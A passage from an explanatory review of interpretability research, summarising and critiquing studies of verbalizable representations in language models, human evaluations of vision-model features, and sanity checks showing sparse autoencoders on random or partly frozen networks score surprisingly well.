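A different approach is to start from words and ask how much of a model's activity they cover. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic call a representation verbalizable if it tends to make the model produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. To find such representations, they compute how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final layer at that position and every later one, and then take the average:

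$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final layer into scores for output tokens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, because a table of derivatives like $J_\ell$ is called a Jacobian. Averaging separates what makes the model likely to say "spider" across many contexts from what makes it say "spider" in one particular sentence.

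A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of these directions could probably reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore count only the part of an activation that a few directions can reproduce, which they call the J-space. They describe the number of directions they allow as somewhat arbitrary, and they vary it between experiments.

Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-space contains a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. The model depends on it more than its size suggests. Given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude activates the direction for "spider" partway through its layers, although neither the sentence nor the answer contains that word. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one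 for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, the model's success at multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero, and it summarised texts and wrote rhyming verse worse than a much smaller model.

The model still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Most of what a language model does therefore relies on representations outside the J-space.

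Less than a tenth of a model is verbalizable, but people may be able to interpret more than that. "Verbalizable" describes what the model is ready to say, whereas a feature is interpretable if people can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues mention internal representations of a word's part of speech and of the length of a line in characters, which people can describe whether or not the model would mention them. The lens also misses some concepts that have names. Its basic form has directions only for single tokens, so it has none for a concept that takes several tokens to write, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

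In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Some representation outside the J-space must therefore have carried the information that the text was Spanish, a concept people easily understand.

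## How well people understand the features of vision transformers

Features of image models are easier to test on people than those of language models, because anyone can look at a picture and point to the part they think a feature responds to. The first large comparisons used convolutional networks, an older kind of image model that slides small filters across the picture. Each filter is a unit, and its activations form a map of where in the image it responds.

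### Matching units to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared these maps with regions of images that people had labelled. Their dataset covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and gives each concept an English name. For each unit $k$, they kept only the 0.5% of locations, across all images, where the unit fired most strongly. They then measured how well this mask $M_k$ overlapped with the regions $L_c$ labelled as concept $c$:

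$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

This score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the mask and the labelled regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

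Freiesleben calls this threshold surprisingly low and notes that nobody explained the choice. Even the best examples reach only about 0.3 (the highest on Bau and colleagues' project page is 0.293). In ResNet, which had the most detectors, only a small fraction of the units meet the threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

A score of 0.04 is harder to reach for large concepts than for small ones. A unit's mask covers just 0.5% of the total image area, so if a concept covers 10%, a unit that fires strongly only inside it can score at most 0.05. If the concept also covers 0.5%, a unit reaches 0.04 when only 8% of its mask falls on the concept. Freiesleben's criticism is therefore fair for small concepts, but the low scores for large ones are partly a result of the method.

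The list of concepts is another limit, because a unit that matches a familiar concept gets a low score if that concept isn't on the list. Bau and colleagues had human raters check the automatic labels for units in the network AlexNet that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people.

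Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, so that each new unit was a blend of the original ones. The number of concepts that individual units detected fell by 80%. The next layer could undo the rotation, leaving the network's predictions exactly the same, so they concluded that a network can be accurate whether or not its units are interpretable. This result is about single units. The rotation moves the old directions without destroying them, so a method that looks for directions, such as an SAE, could in principle still find them.

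### Larger models and a forced choice

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether a person who studies a unit can predict what it will do. Network Dissection compares units with labels and doesn't measure this. The paper covered nine models, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images. For each of about 84 random units per model, participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activated it more.

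With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret. Synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped less than photographs. They helped significantly more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which relies less on non-robust features, than for the ordinary version, but photographs were still better.

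The 80% accuracy overstates how well people understood the units, because participants could recognise a unit's extremes without knowing how it behaved in general. The two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset, which made the choice as easy as possible. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead took the images from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy fell sharply for both models they retested, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance.

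Participants can also choose the right image in this test without knowing what the unit detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a control experiment, which replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still see the weakly activating examples and rule out the new image that looked more like those. If the weak examples all show corn, for instance, the picture of corn is probably the wrong answer.

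Zimmermann and colleagues had scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, with ResNet-50 about 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. The reversal is uncertain, because each baseline has a margin of error of about two points, and people who have informative examples may rely less on elimination. But the control shows that a score of 80% includes some correct answers that don't come from understanding the unit.

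### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They compared six vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a token. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from images with category labels, CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. The last four are called foundation models because people reuse them for many tasks.

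For each model, the researchers trained an SAE on the final layer and a simple classifier on the model's output. They took one image from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three SAE features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction for that image. They left out features that fired on more than 10% of all patches. Some features were selected for several images, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

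Participants saw one synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph that showed where the feature fired. Then they did one of two tasks:

- In the localizability task, they clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to fire.
- In the semanticity task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

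To score a click, the researchers looked up the clicked pixel in the new image's heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose values are no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature fires on one small spot, so that its average value is higher than its value at 80% of the pixels. A click on a pixel at the 90th percentile scores 0.75, and a click on one at the 40th percentile scores 0.25. A click on a pixel with exactly the average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance and report as 50.

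Clicks scattered evenly over this image would average 0.35, so random clicking can't explain a score above 50 for features that fire on small areas. A more realistic worry is that people tend to click on the main object whatever the examples show. They would often be right, because the researchers chose features that help to classify the image. Researchers could measure how much of the score comes from this habit by asking people to click without seeing any examples.

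The researchers scored descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, they cropped each photograph to the part where the feature was most active and used a version of CLIP to measure how closely the description matched these crops. Descriptions paired with crops from other features gave a chance level of 0.19. To measure agreement, they calculated how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. They used about 300 features per model for this second task.

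The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The first three scores are medians:

| Model | Learned from | Localizability (chance 50) | Plausibility (chance 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
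| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

In every model, people could partly predict where a typical feature would fire, and their descriptions fitted the images better than chance. These features matter for classification, so the result is good evidence that many useful features make some sense to people. It doesn't show what share of the features people can interpret, because the median reveals little about the worst features and the study set no threshold for understanding. A correct click also doesn't meet the stricter standard, because it tests whether a person can predict where in an image a feature fires, but not whether they can predict if it fires in that image at all.

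Colin and colleagues' main conclusion is that foundation models are less interpretable than a supervised model of the same size. The comparison with ViT-B supports this on both tasks. However, ViT-S, which is also supervised, scores almost the same on localizability as CLIP and DINOv3. When the researchers rescored the clicks using heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B still came first (73.8), but ViT-S (69.2) fell below DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2).

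The choice of features may also favour the supervised models, which learned to predict category labels, and those labels are human concepts. The study selected features by how much they helped to predict similar categories, so it would have included few of a foundation model's features for judging depth or following a moving object. Those features might be easier or harder to understand than the ones tested.

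The plausibility scores are close together, and the scorer is a version of one of the models under test, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images with text. A supervised model came first and SigLIP last with every scorer. The results may also depend on the SAEs. When the researchers trained a second SAE from a different random start, only 50.1% of CLIP's features and 50.7% of DINOv3's reappeared, compared with 83.7% of DINOv2's. But when they counted only the features that reappeared, each localizability score changed by at most about three points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

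DINOv2 got the highest confidence ratings even though it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The average confidence ratings differ little, so this doesn't prove that DINOv2 is especially misleading. But people can evidently feel they understand a feature when they can't locate it or agree on what it is. This is a problem for any study that relies on raters to judge whether they understand a feature.

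### Capability, locality and human categories

Colin and colleagues asked which properties of a model are associated with higher interpretability. They ranked the six models on each property and on each interpretability score, then compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. A negative correlation means that models high in one ranking tend to be low in the other.

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
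|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at classifying images | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at labelling each region of an image | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at telling which patches belong to the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| How local the features are | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Agreement with people on broad categories | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

None of the correlations with accuracy is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test, so a fairly strong relationship could easily go undetected. Six of the nine correlations with accuracy are between −0.48 and −0.77, which would also fit a trade-off in which more capable models are harder to understand.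 The study does show that better performance doesn't reliably bring better interpretability, since the most interpretable of its models were not the most accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues had already reached this last conclusion with different models and a different test.

The evidence on locality is stronger. A feature is local if its activation is concentrated in a small part of the image, which Colin and colleagues measured from its heatmap of $n$ pixel values $\mathbf{x}$:

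$$H(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_1 / \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. $H$ is 0 if every pixel has the same value and 1 if only one pixel is active. A likely explanation for the correlation is that people can tell what to look at when the active area is small, but have to guess what its parts have in common when it is large.

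Scoring the descriptions against whole photographs instead of crops gave similar results. This suggests that the link isn't an artefact of the crops, which leave out most of what a widespread feature responds to. DINOv3 also fits the locality explanation. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability, although the two models differ in other ways as well. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activations were and how well people understood it. The two results may be compatible, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared single neurons, not whole models, and their participants never had to say where a unit fired. No test on more than six models has yet supported the locality explanation.

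The last row of the table concerns how people judge similarity. Most people would say that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass, because buffaloes and spiders are both animals. Models that matched such broad judgements had more interpretable features. Matching people's judgements on fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, did not predict interpretability. Relying on the same parts of an image as people do did not predict it either, which suggests that a model can use the right region and still represent it in an unfamiliar way.

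If this finding holds, it would connect a model's overall organisation to whether people understand its parts, which would be important, but it is tentative for now. The correlations of 0.84 and 0.85 are significant only under an approximation that works poorly for six models, and a second dataset of broad judgements gave lower correlations of 0.71, 0.6 and 0.6. Colin and colleagues also computed more than two dozen correlations, so a few would probably look significant by chance. They acknowledge that they studied few models and that properties that vary together are hard to separate.

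They suggest that foundation models may perform well partly because of "superhuman" features, which are effective but hard for people to understand. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP are consistent with this, but could also be explained by familiar content spread over large areas, or by features that the SAE divided badly.

### What CLIP's features have that DINOv2's seem to lack

We might expect a model that learns from text to have features closer to human concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features from CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. One CLIP feature fires on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another fires on car accidents,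 crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The images in each group look very different, so the features must respond to something more abstract than shape or colour.

The researchers then looked for the closest matching features in DINOv2. The best match for "Brazil" responded to Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. No single DINOv2 feature responded to accidents in every visual style, though some responded to particular signs of an accident, such as crumpled metal in photographs. Stevens and colleagues conclude that training with text leads CLIP to group images by meaning, while training on images alone produces features tied to a visual style.

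The examples are striking, but the researchers chose them by hand and don't report how common such features are. They also started only with concepts they had found in CLIP. Starting with DINOv2's features might have turned up others that CLIP lacks. The two models also learned from different collections of images, so the text may not be the only cause.

Abstract features are not necessarily easier to understand either. Of the four foundation models in Colin and colleagues' study, CLIP had the best descriptions, but SigLIP, which also learned from text, had the worst. A feature for crumpled metal is less abstract than one for accidents, but people can understand it just as well.

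Stevens and colleagues also tested whether features had the effects their descriptions predict. They encoded an image's activations with the SAE, lowered one feature and rebuilt the activations. They then added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that any change in the output came from the feature alone. When they lowered a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP, a classifier relabelled a picture of a blue jay as Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, the model now labelled a beach as "earth, ground" and "water", but its labels for the rest of the picture barely changed.

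In both cases, the description predicted what effect the feature had, in addition to when it fired. The sand example also shows that a model can form a recognisable feature without any text or labels. Like the country features, these examples are selected successes.

### Features in earlier layers

Colin and colleagues tested only the final layer, where features may be unusually easy to understand. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers mixed SAE features with neurons and, without knowing which was which, answered yes, maybe or no to whether they could interpret each one. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated SAE features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Early and late layers generally scored higher than the middle ones.

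Some middle-layer features responded to the narrow space between two objects or to vanishing points, where parallel lines seem to meet in the distance. People have words for these things but rarely look for them, so recognising such a feature takes effort. Low ratings in the middle layers may partly reflect how long raters were willing to look. The ratings also measure whether people think they understand a feature, not whether they can predict what it does, which is the same weakness that DINOv2's confidence scores revealed.

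The researchers also annotated about 6,600 features by hand. Early layers mostly had features for colours, lines and other simple patterns, and later layers had more for objects and their parts. One feature in the middle of the supervised model fired on the foreheads of many different animals. Another, in the first layer, fired on L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lay within a single patch. This would seem arbitrary to someone who looked only at whole photographs, but it makes sense to anyone who knows where the patches are. Similarly, the language-model feature for single digits in base64 makes sense only to someone who knows how the tokenizer divides text.

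To check that the features matter to the model, the researchers kept only the SAE features most important for a prediction and measured how much of the model's score for the predicted class remained. Averaged over different numbers of features, 94.1% of the score remained for the supervised model, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. When they kept neurons instead, the best results were 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%. A limited set of SAE features therefore accounts for most of how these models classify an image. The test doesn't use the descriptions people gave the features, so the results would be the same if some of those descriptions were wrong.

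### Position, background and the whole image

Some useful features don't correspond to any object. The same study found that the supervised model has position features, which fire on a particular row, column or patch whatever the picture shows. Together they cover the whole image. A position feature is simple to describe ("fires in the top left corner"), but the images that activate it most strongly may have nothing else in common. A rater who compared only the subjects of those images would probably call the feature uninterpretable, but would see the pattern immediately from the heatmaps.

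Other features carry information about the whole image. Earlier research found that large vision transformers reuse a few patches in uninformative areas, such as plain background, to store this information. These patches, called outlier tokens, have unusually large activations and lose much of the detail about their own part of the picture. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, showed that their locations are unstable. They cut two overlapping crops from the same image, one patch apart, and compared CLIP's attention in the area that both crops shared. For the smallest of their three CLIP models, attention to outlier tokens shifted by an average of 5.4 patches between the crops, compared with 2.5 for other tokens.

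Ro and colleagues used this comparison to score individual SAE features. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most and measured how far its activation moved between the two crops, as a fraction of the shared area's diagonal. A feature scores low if it stays with the same part of the picture and high if it depends on the wider context. Most features in the three CLIP models had low scores, but a distinct group had high ones. When the researchers removed each group in turn, they found that the low-scoring features mainly carried fine spatial detail, while the high-scoring ones mainly carried information about the scene as a whole.

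Researchers who judge features only by their subject can easily miss how much of the image each feature draws on. Ro and colleagues point out that a feature labelled "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond only to the texture of fur. According to Ro and colleagues, Pach and colleagues' Monosemanticity Score measures how well an SAE feature corresponds to a single concept. The score doesn't measure how much of the image the feature draws on.

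The click test also works poorly for whole-image features. Suppose a feature means "this is a kitchen" and the model stores it in a patch of blank wall. People might correctly predict that it fires on pictures of kitchens and how it affects the model's answer, but they couldn't predict which patch it will use. The feature would get a low localizability score even though its meaning is obvious. This may explain some of the apparent advantage of local features, but it can't explain all of it, because DINOv2 and SigLIP also scored poorly on descriptions, which don't require anyone to predict a location.

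## Whether interpretability scores show what a model has learned

If an SAE feature has a high interpretability score, a description predicts when it fires. The model's training may be responsible, but the score could also reflect patterns already in the text, or chance, since some of tens of thousands of arbitrary directions will happen to match a familiar concept. To measure the influence of the text, researchers can train an SAE on an untrained network. To measure the influence of chance, they can fix part of the SAE at random values and see how far its scores fall.

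### How an untrained network can have a feature for one word

A transformer begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Before training, these numbers are random, but a token gets the same list every time it occurs. Suppose 50,000 tokens have random embeddings of length one in 4,096 dimensions. The dot product of the embedding of "small" with itself is 1. Its dot product with any other token's embedding is a random number close to zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, and even the largest of these will almost certainly be below 0.1. A feature that points in the direction of "small" and fires when the dot product is above 0.5 therefore responds only to "small".

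Later layers need not destroy this pattern. If a layer multiplies its input by a random matrix, it moves every instance of "small" to the same new point. Attention mixes in information from other tokens, but the residual stream adds this to the token's own list and does not replace it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe the linear case with an equation. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and let the columns of $D$ be the features' directions. Then, apart from noise,

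$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} \quad\Rightarrow\quad W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The random matrix $W$ changes the directions but leaves the sparse list $\mathbf{z}$ unchanged, so an SAE can still find it. The equation doesn't cover nonlinear steps such as ReLU, but in simulations, small random networks with a ReLU made both word vectors and pure noise easier to reconstruct from a few active entries. Heap and colleagues do not determine whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or also add sparse structure.

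### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- The normal trained model.
- The model at the start of its training, before it had learned anything.
- A model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
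- A model with random weights that kept the trained embeddings.
- A control, in which the trained model received a new random embedding for every token each time it occurred, so that "small" never looked the same twice.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each SAE. For each feature, it then read texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the feature had fired on those tokens.

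In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures also tended to be more similar between the trained and random versions than between either and the control. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits the earlier finding of Bricken and colleagues, who could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one using automated scores.

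The example features suggest why the scores overlap. At the start of training, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had a feature for "papers" and another for "trainers". A version with fully random weights had one that fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It is easy to predict when such features will fire from a description that names the token, but the descriptions were sometimes much worse. For example, Llama described the "Stark" feature as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

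To measure how far a feature depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy. If a share $p_v$ of a feature's activation in its strongest examples falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features stayed close to single tokens.

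Entropy alone does not measure how abstract a feature is. The control had the highest entropy because its features fired on many tokens, with no pattern that a description could capture. High entropy together with a high interpretability score is more informative, since the description then predicts a feature's firing across many different words. Heap and colleagues found such features only in the trained model. In the random versions, descriptions predicted firing less accurately for features that responded to more tokens.

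An average interpretability score can be high because many features track single words, which requires no learning. As Heap and colleagues say explicitly, this doesn't mean that a trained model's features are just as simple as an untrained model's. But researchers should report a score alongside that of a comparable untrained model, especially when they use it to claim that training produces features people understand.

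### Finding features that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones. These settings matched the data, an advantage researchers don't have with a real model.

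The four types differ in how they limit the number of active entries. TopK keeps a fixed number for each input, while BatchTopK sets a total for each batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. All features were equally common in one setting, while in the other some were about 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to the long tail of rare features in language models.

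| SAE type | Recovered when features were equally common | Recovered when frequencies varied |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, the three unsuccessful SAE types still accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while learning the wrong features. TopK succeeded, so the task was solvable, and the other types failed because of their design or training.

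When frequencies varied, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, and the features they recovered were almost all common ones. This makes the low percentages less alarming than they look. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firing, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE that recovers only the common features therefore misses most of the features but a much smaller share of the firing. It could still miss many rare features that are useful whenever they occur.

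The artificial data differ from real activations in ways that could matter. Their features occur independently, and each activation combines 20 features in only 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active entries in 2,304 dimensions. But TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial test whose features are correlated. With 20 active entries, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest SAE direction was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. TopK showed no such advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions were competitive with the trained one.

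### SAEs with random parts

To test SAEs on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines, each with one part fixed or nearly fixed at random values. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder contains the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction.

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, but its encoder learns when to use them.
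- The soft-frozen decoder has directions that start at random and can move only slightly. Their cosine similarity with the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder responds to random mixtures of the activations. Training changes only the threshold at which each feature fires and the direction it adds.

They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. In the paper's summary, the baselines and the trained SAEs score 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing. These figures come from BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma. The soft-frozen decoder produced the baseline scores for interpretability (given as 0.88 in the main text) and editing, and the frozen decoder produced the one for probing.

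In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini used a description of a feature to classify 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, and the score was based on how many it classified correctly. The probing test measured how well the one or five most relevant features predicted a concept, such as sentiment or the language of a text. In the editing test, researchers copied feature activations from one word to another. For example, changing "Paris" so that the model places it in Japan should not change the model's answer about which language people in Paris speak. The editing score averaged success at changing the target and at leaving everything else unchanged.

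| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave everything else alone but fail to change the target. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only a little better than no edit, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is well above it. In the other two layers tested, the baselines almost matched the trained SAEs at editing, but this is weaker evidence because the trained SAEs themselves scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

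Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with baseline SAEs that had random parts, using three random seeds for each comparison. The fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. It is more accurate to say that the baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs than that they matched them, although they came much closer than most people would expect.

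### How much a nearly frozen direction can learn

The soft-frozen decoder provides the closest matches in interpretability and editing, so the case against the usual scores depends heavily on how random that decoder is. It is not entirely random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows training to turn each direction by about 37 degrees. A summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on Hugging Face describes the frozen parts as "randomly initialized and never trained", which is true only of the other two baselines.

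If a direction starts at $\mathbf{r}$ and turns as far as it can, it becomes

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where training can choose $\mathbf{u}$ freely among all directions at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. Suppose that the model stores a concept along a direction at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. The SAE's direction starts with no relation to the concept and can end with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a cosine similarity of zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.6 is almost 30 standard deviations from chance.

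The sum of several such features can match a concept more closely than any one of them. If ten of them turn towards the same concept, their parts along it add up to $10 \times 0.6 = 6$. Their random parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, for a total length of about $0.8\sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$. The sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the concept. Korznikov and colleagues don't show that their SAEs do this, but the constraint allows it, and these SAEs have 160 active features at a time.

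One argument that the baseline cannot find real features is a calculation that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below one in $10^{315}$. This means a soft-frozen direction will almost never point exactly at a given feature. The direction could still learn something about the feature, though, because it can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any feature.

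The encoder also learns freely in this baseline. The interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and not on the decoder's direction. An SAE that scores 0.88 may therefore have learned a great deal about when a concept is present. The baseline result still matters for steering, in which researchers add the decoder's direction to the model's activations, because a good description of when a feature fires does not show that the model uses that feature's direction.

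Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits on how far each direction could turn. At a minimum cosine similarity of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the score for probing with one feature fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. Most of the editing score therefore remained under the tighter limit. However, a turn of 18 degrees is still enough to give a direction a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with a chosen direction, far above chance.

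This objection doesn't apply to when the frozen encoder's features fire, because each feature responds to a fixed random mixture of the trained model's activations. About 30% of these features had interpretability scores above 0.7, including some that seemed to follow fairly abstract themes, so a random mixture can look like a meaningful feature. But the trained SAE averaged 0.90, so the score does separate random firing patterns from learned ones. It is much worse at separating trained SAEs from those in which only the decoder is nearly fixed.

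Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. All of the real activations they used came from trained models. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether Gemma and Llama have learned human concepts, and much more about whether the usual scores prove that an SAE has found the right directions for those concepts.

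### Scores checked against annotated images

Labelled images offer another way to test the scores, because people have already recorded which concepts are present. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and everyday scenes from the COCO dataset labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 for these images.

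Their first measure, MATCHScore, checks how well an SAE's features match the annotations. Suppose that 100 birds have striped bellies and that a feature fires on 80 images, 60 of which show such a bird. Its precision $P$ is $60/80 = 0.75$ and its recall $R$ is $60/100 = 0.6$, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.67$$

An SAE may divide one attribute among several features, so the method can also combine up to three of them. It picks the feature that fits best, sets aside the images that this feature covers, and looks for another that fits the rest. MATCHScore is the average $F_1$ over all attributes. Combining features gave consistently better matches than using one.

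A feature can match an attribute without responding to it, for example if striped birds usually sit on branches and the feature detects branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one thing at a time. In 2,933 pairs of bird images, they changed a single attribute, such as a breast from solid to spotted. In 2,534 pairs of scenes, they removed one kind of object. Their second measure, TAPAScore, is

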